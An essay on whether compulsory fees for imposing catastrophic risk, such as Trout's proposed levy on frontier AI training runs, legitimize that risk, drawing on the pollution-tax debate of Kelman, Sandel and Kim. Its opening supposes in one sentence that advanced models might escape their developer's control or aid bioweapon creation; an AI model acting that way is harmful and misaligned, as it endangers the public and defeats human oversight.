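# Whether charging a fee for imposed risk legitimizes the risk

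## What a risk levy is, and three things "legitimize" can mean

A risk levy is a compulsory payment for exposing other people to a chance of harm, owed whether or not the harm occurs. For example, a government might charge a company a fee for training a very large artificial intelligence (AI) model. Many experts think such models could one day contribute to a disaster, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping their developer's control. Nobody can know in advance whether this particular model will, but the company owes the fee because the training run has put other people at risk.

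Critics of such charges say that a government that charges companies for imposing a danger turns a wrong into something they can buy. Defenders answer that developers already impose the danger without paying, so a fee can only make the terms worse for developers. Much of the argument depends on the word "legitimize", which can describe a change in the law, in what is right, or in what people think is right. A fee could cause any one of these changes without the others.

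### Why charge before the harm

The law usually deals with dangerous conduct through liability. Whoever causes the harm pays for it afterwards, and the prospect of paying makes people careful. This works only on those who can pay. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay for the harm it may cause. Such a firm has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond what its assets could cover. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes advanced AI as an extreme case because few if any parties could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

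How well this describes real AI companies depends on the size of the disaster. In a later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could meet a liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. He thought that smaller startups probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to if investors were still willing to give them new money. He put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, but Reuters has since reported more than thirty times that, in "Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says" (August 2026). A disaster could also cost far more than $20 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone, which is more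 than any AI developer could pay.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout gives a further reason for charging early, which would apply even to a company that could pay any damages. The developers who get ahead are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger. A bill that might arrive in some future year does little to correct their optimism, whereas a payment due now enters this year's accounts.

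Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed repairing liability instead, by having courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents associated with uninsurable risks, so that a company pays for the catastrophe it nearly caused. Trout doubts this would work. American courts have never used punitive damages this way and might find it unconstitutional. Such accidents may also be hard to find, and juries would have to guess how they relate to the larger risk, so a company facing erratic awards might reasonably spend its money on legal defense.

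### How much to charge

The basic formula is short:

fee = probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose a developer's work carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. The fee is then $1 billion a year. If the company finds a safeguard that halves the chance, its fee drops to $500 million, so it will buy any such safeguard that costs less than $500 million a year. That is also what the safeguard is worth to everyone else, since it removes $500 million of expected loss. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

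Under liability alone, the same company can lose no more than its assets. If those assets are $500 billion, its own expected loss is $50 million a year, and halving the chance of disaster saves it $25 million. A safeguard that does this for $100 million is therefore not worth the money to the company, even though it is a bargain for the public.

Let *x* be yearly spending on safety, *p(x)* the chance of disaster given that spending, and *L* the loss. A company that pays the fee wants to minimize *x* + *p(x)L*, so it keeps spending until one more dollar on safety cuts the expected loss by just one dollar, where −*p′(x)L* = 1. A judgment-proof company, whose assets *A* are smaller than *L*, minimizes *x* + *p(x)A* instead and spends too little on safety.

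Economists call this kind of charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. It is set equal to the harm an activity does to others, so that the actor takes that harm into account. The fee is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If the true chance in the example is 1 in 1,000, the right fee is $10 billion and the company is paying a tenth of it. For human extinction, no market or court record supplies a value for *L*, so somebody has to choose one.

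The fee must also fall when the company becomes safer, but many real charges do not. According to Trout, regulators in the American indemnity programme for nuclear power calculated each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower the fee only by designing a smaller plant. Trout is harsher about the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax per barrel. In Trout's view, the fund secures money for victims but gives an oil company no reason to spill less.

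### Trout's indemnity scheme

In 2024, Trout proposed the AI Disaster Insurance Program, which is more elaborate than a tax. It would require every developer that trains a model above a threshold of "effective compute" to take part. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. The developer would pay a fee for each run based on its effective compute.

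The government needs both parts of the formula to set the fee. An agency, perhaps the Department of Homeland Security, estimates how bad various disasters would be. The probabilities come from a regular survey, perhaps yearly, of experts inside and outside the industry, including the developers who will pay. Respondents would estimate, for example, how likely a given disaster is within a given time for an AI trained on a given amount of compute. The fee scale stays fixed until the next survey, and a developer that skipped the last one is not allowed to train a new frontier model until then.

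Developers gain by calling the risk small. To address this, Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the other experts will answer. The organizers pay the most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Under this rule, experts earn the most by answering honestly, provided that each expects enough of the others to be honest.

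Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, since lower estimates could reduce their fees. Trout suggests either making the survey payments large enough to outweigh that incentive or ignoring a developer's own estimate when the agency sets that developer's fee. With the second option, a company that understated the risk would help only its competitors. The great majority of respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine collusion heavily and reward those who report it.

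In return for the fee, the developer receives an indemnity, a promise by the state to bear the developer's liability if the harm occurs. The indemnity deserves more suspicion than the fee. Under a plain tax, a company that pays too little now may still have to pay damages later, but an indemnity removes that liability. If the experts set the probability of harm too low, the developer could have less reason to take care than it had before the scheme. Trout would reply that developers already escape part of this liability, since no government can credibly promise to refuse relief to disaster victims or to let a critical industry collapse. On that view, the state already provides a guarantee for free, and the scheme at least makes developers pay for it.

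The revenue goes to AI programmes in the public interest, especially research on making AI safe, which every developer needs but would prefer another to fund. Developers contribute to projects they choose, and the government tops up their contributions using a formula called Quadratic Financing, which favours projects with many backers. If ten companies give $1 million each, the formula brings the project's total to $100 million, whereas a project that receives $10 million from a single company gets no top-up.

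Trout remarks near the end of the proposal that "from another angle" it is a Pigouvian tax. This description matters most for the worst outcomes. He concedes in a footnote that governments are also judgment-proof in the face of existential risk, meaning human extinction or something close to it, because there would be no treasury to pay the indemnity and nobody to claim it. For those outcomes the programme is insurance in name only, and the fee is justified only if it makes developers more careful beforehand. That effect is untested. Trout asks for more trials of the survey method and the funding formula, and for an expiry date to be written into the programme.

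### What the insurance proposals add

Since then Trout has joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance firm with a commercial interest in the subject, and his later work gives private insurers a larger role. In December 2025 he proposed that the few developers at the frontier should have to buy about $2 billion or more of cover against specific catastrophes. The policies would have to cover events that insurers normally exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological and nuclear weapons. A company could not meet the requirement through a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the parent would then be assessing its own risk.

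Insurers told him that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover at 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. He expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together, modeled on one that American nuclear operators created. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to watch one another.

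*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report, has 37 authors, including employees of insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, though only Trout takes responsibility for all of its claims. The report repeats the case for a mutual and adds catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster strikes, and special liability rules that could spread a bankrupt developer's debts across the rest of the industry. The government would act as a backstop to these measures.

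Their model for that last layer is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under it, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. They write that the state might ask AI developers for security measures, transparency or "premium contributions" in exchange for a similar promise. The fee, which was the core of the 2024 scheme, is now one of several things a government could ask for.

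A compulsory insurance premium resembles a risk levy in that the developer has to pay for endangering others whether or not a disaster happens. But the premium goes into a pool that compensates victims, and losses far below $10 trillion would exhaust private pools. For literal extinction, Trout says that premiums paid to the government would be "effectively a Pigouvian tax", which is the position he started from.

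### What governments charge for now

No government was known to have adopted a charge for catastrophic AI risk by November 2026. The US Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's draft bill relies on outside evaluators and, as a last resort, a judge who could halt a model. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), lists duties to test, plan and report, but no fee for the remaining risk.

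New York has gone further than Congress. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out the definitions. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts extra duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A legislature has therefore defined the kind of threshold that Trout's scheme would need.

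The Act does involve payments. The compliance guide *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the National Law Review, mentions "assessment payments" in its advice to large developers, but it gives no amount or formula and does not link the payments to how dangerous a model is. The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua reports in *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* that the state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the law. A charge that only recovered such costs would be a payment for supervision and would not rise with the danger.

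The same test applies to the many proposals to tax AI companies. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports calls from lawmakers of both parties for heavy taxes, among other measures. Most such plans have little to do with catastrophe. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) sorts the purposes of AI taxes into correcting harmful activity, redistributing costs and gains, and paying for oversight. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would start a public wealth fund through a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would collect contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. These taxes would raise revenue or help displaced workers, and a company would owe the same amount whether its model was harmless or dangerous.

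Virginia comes closer to a risk levy. Its lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use, and a data centre can cut its bill by using less. But the tax applies to a cost that neighbours already bear, while a risk levy applies to harm that may never happen. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the social costs of AI, so a risk levy would still belong with their corrective taxes.

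### Prices, sanctions and norms

A payment to the government can be either a price or a sanction. The legal scholar Robert Cooter defines a price as a payment for doing what is permitted, and a sanction as a detriment imposed for doing what is forbidden. A driver who puts $20 in a parking meter pays a price. One who gets a $20 ticket for blocking a fire hydrant loses the same amount, but as a sanction for breaking the law.

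New York's RAISE Act contains clear sanctions. According to National Law Review, a large developer can face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as ignoring its own published safety framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. Trout's fee, by contrast, is a price, because a developer who pays it and trains the model has fully complied with the law. Governments can also use a mandate, which sets a limit or requires a technology but doesn't charge for harm within the limit. Under a ceiling on the size of training runs, for example, a company just below the ceiling would pay nothing for the risk it still imposed.

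Both laws and norms restrain people. A norm is a shared expectation that people ought not to do something, upheld by conscience and by the disapproval of others. An engineer may refuse to release a model because she could not live with the consequences, or because her colleagues would despise her for it. Moral stigma is others' disapproval of an act and of those who do it. Most norms are never written into law, but sometimes a statute and a norm support the same conduct. For example, the text of the RAISE amendment published by the New York State Senate includes the hope that developers will take "due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

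The fear about risk levies is that paying might weaken the norm. Researchers call this crowding out: a fall in moral or social motivation caused by introducing a payment or penalty, best known from day-care centres that began to fine parents for arriving late. Crowding out could make a fee increase the risk. Suppose conscience alone had led the developer in the earlier example to hold the chance of disaster at 1 in 20,000. Suppose also that its managers, once they were paying, felt free to do only what saved them money and let the chance rise to 1 in 10,000. The treasury would collect $1 billion a year while the public faced twice the danger. The formula doesn't rule this out, because *p(x)* doesn't account for shame. Trout discusses a different effect, in which capable private insurers leave governments with less reason to build up their own expertise, and this could happen even if engineers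 were as conscientious as before.

### Permission, wrong and opinion

"Legitimize" can first mean to give legal permission, so that the law allows the act once the fee is paid. We can usually tell whether a fee does this by reading the statute. Trout's scheme does, because a developer above the threshold must pay in order to train. But we learn little from this about what the fee has changed, since a developer may have been free to train the same model before the scheme began.

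"Legitimize" can also mean making the act morally permissible, so that after payment it no longer wrongs those exposed. A statute cannot establish this, because it depends on what people owe to those they endanger, on whether consent is necessary, and perhaps on who receives the money. Faivre and Cen, who favour AI taxes in general, accept that some harms to rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation. Someone who considers exposure to catastrophe a violation of rights could make the same objection to a risk levy.

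Perceived acceptability increases when people come to regard the act as less wrong. Surveys and experiments can test whether this happens, but people can be mistaken. They may excuse a company that is still wronging them, or keep condemning one that has made full amends.

Suppose a country adopts Trout's scheme and a developer pays $1 billion to train a model there. Such a run was already lawful before the fee and remains so. A farmer on another continent bears the same small chance of dying in the disaster as before. She never agreed to that risk, and the money has gone to a foreign treasury, which will spend it on research the developers wanted. If she had a moral complaint against the company before the fee, it is hard to see how the payment resolves it.

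Meanwhile, voters in the developer's country may decide that a company that pays the levy has done its part, and stop objecting. The law would then permit the run and the public would accept it, but the farmer's complaint would be as valid as before. Or the voters might learn that their government values the expected damage at $1 billion a year, and be angrier than they were when the company paid nothing.

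## The view that charging for a harm removes its stigma

Critics of pollution charges have worried for more than fifty years that voters will stop objecting to a company once it has paid. When economists urged governments to tax each ton of pollution, many environmentalists replied that this would mean selling "licenses to pollute". Blinder (1987), in *Hard Heads, Soft Hearts*, cites a remark that Senator Edmund Muskie made in Congress in 1971 as an early example. Blinder, an economist, thought that most such objections were knee-jerk reactions. The slogan covers two complaints, which Nash (2006) names in *Framing Effects and Regulatory Choice*. The "right to pollute" critique is that a charge gives companies a right to do harm, and the "commodification" critique is that it turns clean air into a commodity. Both add to the fear that people will stop regarding pollution as wrong.

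### Kelman on motives and condemnation

The political scientist Steven Kelman took these complaints more seriously than most economists did. In a 1981 article, *Economists and the environmental muddle*, he wrote that economists had spent a decade almost unanimously criticizing how the US government cleaned up air and water. For his book *What Price Incentives?* (1981), he asked congressional staff, environmentalists and industry representatives what they thought of the economists' alternative.

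Economists had taken "license to pollute" as a prediction that companies would pay the charge and pollute as much as before, which leaves out the money a company can save by polluting less. But the Democratic staff and many of the environmentalists had broader objections about how a society should regard pollution. The industry representatives mostly worried about their own industries.

Kelman argued that a government that relies on charges declares itself indifferent to polluters' motives. A company ashamed of its smoke pays the same charge per ton as one that only wants to save money. Blinder readily accepts this description, writing that self-interest is "exactly the idea behind pollution fees". Critics reply that motives matter where nobody is measuring pollution. The legal scholar Holly Doremus warned in 2003 that paying people to behave responsibly might, over time, erode their desire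 to conserve. A manager who has learned to think of pollution as a cost has no reason to limit pollution that the government doesn't charge for.

Kelman also argued that when legislators charge for an act instead of forbidding it, they tell the public what it costs but not that it is wrong. Kim (2023), in *Does Paying to Pollute Make Pollution Seem Less Bad?*, explains how this could change opinion. People take cues from officials, and they may conclude that a pollutant can't be very bad if companies are allowed to release it for a fee.

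The argument about motives also counts against prohibitions, since a factory owner who installs a filter for fear of prosecution is no more public-spirited than one who installs it to save tax. But a prohibition comes with an official judgment that the pollution is wrong, so the case against charges rests mostly on their lack of such a judgment. Kelman did not simply oppose charges. In the book he takes the role of an advocate of incentives and discusses political strategy for getting them adopted.

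### Sandel on fines, fees and litter

The philosopher Michael Sandel brought the argument to a wider audience in December 1997, after the climate conference in Kyoto. The United States had insisted that any binding limits on emissions come with a trading scheme that let countries meet part of their obligations by paying for reductions elsewhere. Sandel objected in *The New York Times* that letting countries buy the right to pollute was like letting people pay to litter. He argued that it would make pollution "just another cost of doing business", when governments ought to be strengthening the stigma against spoiling the environment. He also feared that rich countries would buy their way out of cutting their own emissions and so undermine the sense of shared sacrifice that future cooperation needed. Economists sent the newspaper scathing letters, and *The Morality of Trading and Purchasing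 Pollution Emissions Rights* (1997) defended trading as a responsible way to confront global warming.

In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Sandel put more weight on the difference between a fine and a fee. Heutel and Kelleher quote his definition in *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing* (2024): "Fines register moral disapproval, whereas fees are simply prices that imply no moral judgment." If a rich hiker drops a beer can in the Grand Canyon and regards the fine as the price of not carrying the can out, he has treated a fine as a fee. He has paid everything the law requires, but most people would say he still shouldn't have littered.

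Sandel's fines and fees roughly match Cooter's sanctions and prices. But Cooter sorts payments by whether the law forbids the act, while Sandel sorts them by whether the payment expresses disapproval. The two classifications can differ. Smokers, for example, pay tax on something that is legal but that many people disapprove of.

By 2012 Sandel had partly changed his mind about the comparison with litter. He reasoned that releasing carbon dioxide can't be wrong in itself, since everyone does it by breathing, and that a ton less of it does the same good wherever the cut is made. He now thought the stigma should attach to emitting too much as part of a wasteful way of life. He also granted that a large enough tax on emissions has the virtue of making polluters pay for the damage.

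He still objected to letting rich countries pay others to make the cuts, which he called "the outsourcing of an obligation". In his revised example, the hiker drops his can in the Grand Canyon and hires someone to pick up litter in the Himalayas. Heutel and Kelleher compare this with the American Civil War, when a man could pay to avoid military service. The army might use the money to find another soldier, but the man who paid has still escaped a duty that other citizens had to perform in person.

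The Civil War rule seems wrong partly because poor men couldn't afford to use it. Sandel (2013), in *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*, separates such complaints about fairness from the complaint that buying and selling can corrupt a norm worth keeping. In his example, a market in children would disadvantage poorer parents, but pricing children would also erode the norm of unconditional parental love. The stigma argument is a complaint about corruption, so it would still apply if every polluter were equally rich.

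Sandel uses carbon offsets, which are voluntary payments to cancel out one's emissions, to illustrate how the corruption might happen. Drivers of enormous cars might feel some shame about the fuel they burn. If they can get rid of that shame by paying someone to plant trees in Brazil, they may be less likely to switch to a hybrid. Their cars may also start to look respectable to other people, and the pressure for a collective response to climate change could fade. Critics liken offsets to the indulgences that medieval sinners bought from the church, and the philosopher Robert Goodin makes the same comparison with pollution taxes. Sandel admits that his account is speculative and that the effects of fines and fees on norms vary from case to case.

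### The argument step by step

Kelman and Sandel emphasize different things, but their shared argument about stigma runs roughly as follows:

1. Polluting carries a moral stigma. (Empirical)
2. The stigma makes people pollute less than they would if only the law restrained them. (Empirical)
3. A government that charges for pollution signals that polluting is acceptable as long as the polluter pays. (Partly empirical, because it depends on how people understand the charge)
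4. People who receive this signal attach less stigma to polluting. (Empirical)
5. Therefore the charge reduces the stigma, and polluters lose some of the restraint that came from it. (Conclusion)

The argument doesn't apply to a pollutant that nobody had thought about before, because it has no stigma to lose. The charge might even be the first hint that the pollutant is harmful. Where a stigma does exist, a charge could make people think worse of polluters, either because paying to pollute disgusts them or because they decide that a government that only charges for pollution isn't taking it seriously. Kim considers both possibilities, and in her survey experiment she found no overall fall in stigma under a tax compared with a mandate.

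The critics' argument also depends on the moral premise that the stigma deserves to survive, and some stigmas don't. Kim cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that the stigma on prostitution rests partly on prejudice about women's sexuality. A stigma on pollution that makes other people ill is easier to defend.

Some critics would object to a government treating pollution as something for sale even if the charge changed nobody's opinion of polluting. But they would need a separate argument to show that the charge causes more pollution.

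### Why the loss matters most when the charge is too low

The conclusion above concerns only the restraint that comes from stigma. The charge also gives people a financial reason to avoid causing the harm, so total restraint can increase even if stigma falls.

Let *h* be the harm that one ton of pollution does to others and *t* the charge per ton. Stigma adds *s*, the extra amount per ton that a company would spend to avoid shame and public anger. The company then cuts pollution wherever cutting a ton costs less than *t* + *s*. Ideally, *t* + *s* = *h*, so the company makes every cut that costs less than the harm it prevents.

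If the charge is perfect, *t* already equals *h* and stigma is redundant. It would actually do damage on this reckoning, because the company would spend more on some cuts than they were worth to anyone. (Kim adds the qualification that stigma could still be useful if it reduced pollution more cheaply than formal regulation. And people who think polluters deserve blame may value the stigma whatever its effects.)

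Real charges rarely match the harm exactly. Kim reported in 2023 that less than 5 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions faced a carbon price as high as the World Bank recommended. The US government then estimated the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide at $51, while the best estimate from newer research was $185. If the newer figure was right, a tax of $51 would have left $134 of harm per ton uncovered. Any stigma would have been useful up to the point where it deterred emissions as much as an additional $134 tax.

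Suppose that before the tax, shame deterred a company from polluting as much as a charge of $60 per ton would. (The figures for shame are invented.) If the $51 tax reduces the effect of shame to $30, the combined deterrent is $81 per ton, and the company pollutes less than before. If the tax eliminates the shame, the deterrent falls to $51 and the company pollutes more. A new charge backfires only if it destroys more stigma, measured this way, than the charge itself adds. A $5 tax would therefore backfire if it destroyed just over $5 worth of stigma. The lower the charge, the more harm it leaves for stigma to prevent, and the less it makes up for any stigma it destroys.

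If an economist suggests that the government simply raise the charge, critics can best reply that stigma helps to determine how high the charge is. Voters who think pollution is wrong demand stricter rules, and consumers, employees and investors put pressure on companies directly. If these people stop caring because companies now pay, the government has less reason to correct a charge that was already too low. Writing about carbon markets, the economist Jonathan Aldred similarly argues that a price "sets up a rival account of value". People may start to treat whatever companies pay as the measure of the damage.

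Heutel and Kelleher notice that Goodin's and Sandel's arguments both rely on this effect on policy. They suggest that if environmental policy were effective and just, people who paid the charge might have fulfilled their civic duty. I find that plausible for ordinary pollution, where regulators can measure the damage and adjust the price. With a catastrophic risk, they may not get the chance to do either. If the developer in the earlier example pays a tenth of the right fee, only conscience and public pressure can make up for the other nine tenths, and perhaps nobody will discover the mistake before the disaster.

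### The campaign against Mary Nichols

Kim called the stigma argument "rhetorically powerful" on the podcast Taboo Trades, and she gives a political example in her paper. In late 2020, Mary Nichols was the favourite to run the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President-elect Joe Biden. She led the California Air Resources Board, which oversaw the state's cap-and-trade programme. Under cap and trade, a government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit within that limit.

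On December 2, more than 70 environmental justice groups urged Biden's transition team to choose someone other than Nichols as EPA administrator. In their letter, CEJA's *EPA Administrator Appointment* (2020), they condemned her "bleak track record in addressing environmental racism" and said her agency had repeatedly ignored its environmental justice advisers. They also criticized carbon trading, partly because it would "commodify" the source of the climate crisis.

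Much of their complaint was about where the pollution went. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a plant releases it, but other pollutants from the same plant can harm the people who live nearby. According to KQED's *California Environmental Groups Tell Biden Not to Pick Mary Nichols for EPA*, many of the groups had long argued that the programme let industry pollute neighbourhoods where the air was already unhealthy. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Landmark Climate Policy Faces Growing Claims of Environmental Racism* (2020) cites the Chevron refinery in Richmond, which increased its greenhouse gas emissions while the state's total fell.

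Nichols didn't get the job. Davenport (2020), in *The New York Times*, described the letter as the chief reason. Legal Planet's *Environmental Justice and Climate Action* (2020) also credited the groups' opposition, but called it doubtful that Nichols could have won enough votes in a narrowly divided Senate anyway. Biden instead nominated Michael Regan, North Carolina's top environmental official, who had support among environmental justice campaigners, according to Bogardus (2020) in *Environmental Justice Groups See Ally in Biden's EPA Nominee*.

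Nichols believed that her opponents had "a moral objection to the notion of people paying to pollute". That may be true of some, but the letter is weak evidence that she lost the post because of the stigma argument. Most of its complaints were about fairness in Sandel's sense, and they would apply even if cap and trade had made Californians more ashamed of pollution.

The groups' anger also counts slightly against the stigma argument, since these campaigners still didn't see paying to pollute as acceptable fourteen years after California passed its climate law in 2006. Kim suggests that a charge might make the general public care less while angering those who already care the most. The campaigners were among those who cared the most, so their anger isn't evidence of whether other Californians had stopped minding.

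## The view that uncharged harm is already permitted

When critics object to companies paying to pollute, many economists reply that the companies would usually pollute for free otherwise. Blinder based his case for pollution fees on this point, arguing that companies already use up clean air and water that belong to everyone, and the government doesn't charge them for it.

Every pollution rule short of a ban permits some pollution. If a tax is a license to pollute, then so is a limit of 10 tons of smoke a year, because it lets a factory release up to 10 tons for free.

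### Ten tons for nothing or for $500

Suppose a government is choosing between a limit of 10 tons a year and a tax of $50 a ton.

| The factory emits | Under the 10-ton limit | Under the $50 tax |
|---|---|---|
| 9 tons | Legal, costs nothing | Legal, costs $450 |
| 10 tons | Legal, costs nothing | Legal, costs $500 |
| 11 tons | Illegal, risks a penalty | Legal, costs $550 |

A factory that emits 10 tons obeys the law under either the limit or the tax, and its neighbours breathe the same air. Under the tax, the factory also pays $500, which gives it a reason to emit less. If a filter could remove the tenth ton for $30, fitting it would save the factory a net $20 under the tax but cost it $30 under the limit.

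How much pollution a rule leaves is a separate question from whether the polluter pays for what is left. People who call the tax a license often confuse the two by comparing the tax with a ban. Limits and taxes can both be strict or lax. A limit of 1,000 tons would not restrain this factory, while a tax of $1 million a ton would probably shut it down.

Critics have a stronger case about pollution above the 10-ton limit. A factory that releases an eleventh ton under the limit breaks the law and faces a sanction, but under the tax it owes another $50 and has done nothing illegal. The baseline argument therefore covers only the pollution that the limit would have allowed. A government that wants the eleventh ton to remain illegal can keep the limit and also tax the first 10 tons.

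The same reasoning applies to risk. If a safety rule allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, any company that meets the rule can impose that chance on the public for free. Using the earlier figures, a risk levy would charge the company $1 billion. But the argument is only about what the law permits, and doesn't show that imposing the risk is morally permissible.

### When the alternative is a ban

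The baseline argument fails where the government would otherwise forbid the activity. In 2004, South Africa won international approval to license five hunts of the black rhino, an endangered animal that hunters could not otherwise legally kill. A hunter who paid for a license bought a permission that had not existed before, so supporters of the scheme couldn't argue that hunters were already allowed to kill rhinos without paying. They could still argue that the scheme was good for rhinos, because ranchers who can sell a hunt have a reason to breed the animals and guard them from poachers.

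Heutel and Kelleher concede that mandates, too, may weaken people's own motives. A driver who has to buy an electric car might do less for the environment in other parts of her life. But a ban on making petrol cars means she can't buy a new one, so the policy depends less on whether she still feels she shouldn't buy one.

It can be hard to tell what would happen without a tax. Voters might accept one this year and so never demand the ban they would have won five years later. The history of leaded petrol is mildly reassuring, because the United States banned it for road vehicles even though it had earlier let refineries trade permits to add lead. A refinery that removed more lead than required could sell its spare allotment to one that was falling short (Harvard Magazine, 1999). But regulators had been reducing the permitted amount of lead throughout, so this was an easier case than a tax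 that a government introduces with no plan to end the pollution.

### The economists' replies to Sandel

Sandel's 1997 article against emissions trading angered economists, including some of his colleagues at Harvard. *The New York Times* printed letters from Robert Stavins, Steven Shavell, Eric Maskin and others under the heading "Emissions Trading Will Lead to Less Pollution". By Sandel's account, his critics thought he didn't understand the efficiencies of trade, or even the basic principles of economic rationality. He got one sympathetic email, from his college economics professor, who asked not to be named.

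The economists' main point was about cost. Two years later, Stavins told Harvard Magazine that incentives allow a society to reach "any given level of environmental protection" at a lower overall cost. Suppose two factories each emit 20 tons, and the newer one can cut its pollution for $20 a ton and the older one for $80 a ton. If the government limits each factory to 10 tons, they spend $200 and $800 on cuts, or $1,000 in total. Under a tax of $50 a ton, the newer factory cuts all 20 tons for $400, and the older one cuts nothing and pays $1,000 in tax. Total pollution is 20 tons either way, but the cuts cost $400 under the tax instead of $1,000.

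Trading achieves the same saving. If each factory starts with permits for 10 tons, the newer one can sell all its permits to the older one for between $20 and $80 each. *The Least-Cost Way to Control Climate Change*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, applied this argument to the Kyoto agreement, calling trading a "golden opportunity" to meet the new limits as cheaply as possible.

So far, though, the cuts in the example are cheaper, but pollution is no lower. The newspaper's heading would be right only if governments used the savings to agree to tighter limits than they would otherwise have accepted. That is plausible, since countries are more likely to sign a treaty they can afford, but it is a prediction about politics.

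In the example, the older factory has paid $1,000 without cutting any emissions, which is what Sandel disliked. If the pollutant is soot, people living beside that factory breathe twice as much of it as they would have under the limit. Even when the location doesn't matter, a lower cost isn't evidence that the public will keep disapproving of pollution.

### Whether carbon trading is unethical

Other defenders responded to the moral objections directly. In *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution*, Beckerman and Pasek reject three: that pollution is inherently immoral, that money is the wrong measure of nature's value, and that selling "environmental indulgences" favours the rich.

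The political theorist Simon Caney and the economist Cameron Hepburn published a fuller assessment in 2011, *Carbon Trading: Unethical, Unjust and Ineffective?* Some critics argue that no government can sell pieces of the atmosphere because nobody owns it. Caney and Hepburn reply that a permit gives its holder a right to use the atmosphere but no ownership of it. The holder may emit a fixed amount over a fixed period, and the number of permits falls as the government lowers the cap. They also deny that charging for this use puts a price on the climate itself. Dirix, Peeters and Sterckx (2016), in *Emissions trading ethics*, compare the charge to a hiker's fee for entering an ancient forest. The hiker may see her fee as a contribution to the forest's care, and she doesn't conclude that the forest is worth no more than the fee.

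Caney and Hepburn also answer Sandel's complaint that trading turns a fine into a fee. They argue that someone who buys extra permits does no wrong if the scheme ensures that someone else emits less and can still meet their basic needs. This goes further than the baseline argument because it concerns what is right, not only what the law already allows. But it depends on the cap. When a company pays $50 to emit an extra ton under a plain tax, no other company has to cut a ton in return. Likewise, under a risk levy without a cap, one developer's payment would not oblige another to become safer.

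Caney had argued a year earlier that people can have a right to buy permits and still behave badly by using it. Someone who can afford permits might still have a duty to join others in cutting her own emissions. On this view, a government could let people trade permits while their neighbours still disapproved of those who bought too many. Sandel would doubt that this disapproval could last long alongside a legal market, but Caney's point shows that trading does not logically require it to disappear.

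### A scheme designed to meet the objections

Dirix and colleagues examine five objections to carbon trading and conclude that none is persuasive against a well-designed scheme. In such a scheme, businesses at the production end of the economy have to hold the permits, so ordinary consumers don't buy exemptions for themselves. The government auctions the permits instead of giving them away, and spends the proceeds on reducing emissions, helping people adapt to climate change and compensating its victims.

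The auction is partly meant to answer complaints about inequality. *The Morality of Market Mechanisms* notes that Pope Francis was deeply sceptical of such markets in his encyclical on the environment, and that other critics think they let the rich buy their way out. Dirix and colleagues reply that the revenue could protect poorer households from higher prices, but they leave open whether this would reduce inequality or only offset the harm, which they say depends on future evidence.

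They follow the political theorist Edward Page on crowding out. He argues that any environmental policy might weaken people's own motives to protect the environment, so pricing should be judged by how much it does so compared with the alternatives. Page also suggests that many people and businesses have little concern for the environment to begin with, which leaves little for a policy to weaken. He thinks making businesses hold the permits would limit the problem further, because companies act for profit. But that overlooks the pressure that employees, customers and voters can put on companies.

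Dirix and colleagues are less persuasive on the difference between a fine and a fee. They argue that a person who doesn't care about the environment has no moral concern for the fee to trivialize, while a person who cares deeply will regard the fee as a fine anyway. This leaves out everyone in between, including the people Kelman and Sandel were worried about, who look to the law for guidance on how much to care.

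They concede that the objection "certainly carries force" and that it is important to encourage the right attitude. They propose an escalating tax on anyone who keeps buying large numbers of additional permits, to reflect society's disapproval. The tax would send a clearer moral message but sacrifice some of the savings that made trading attractive. Suppose a heavy emitter pays $100 for its next ton and a light emitter pays $50. The heavy emitter will make a one-ton cut that costs $90, while the light emitter passes up one that costs $60.

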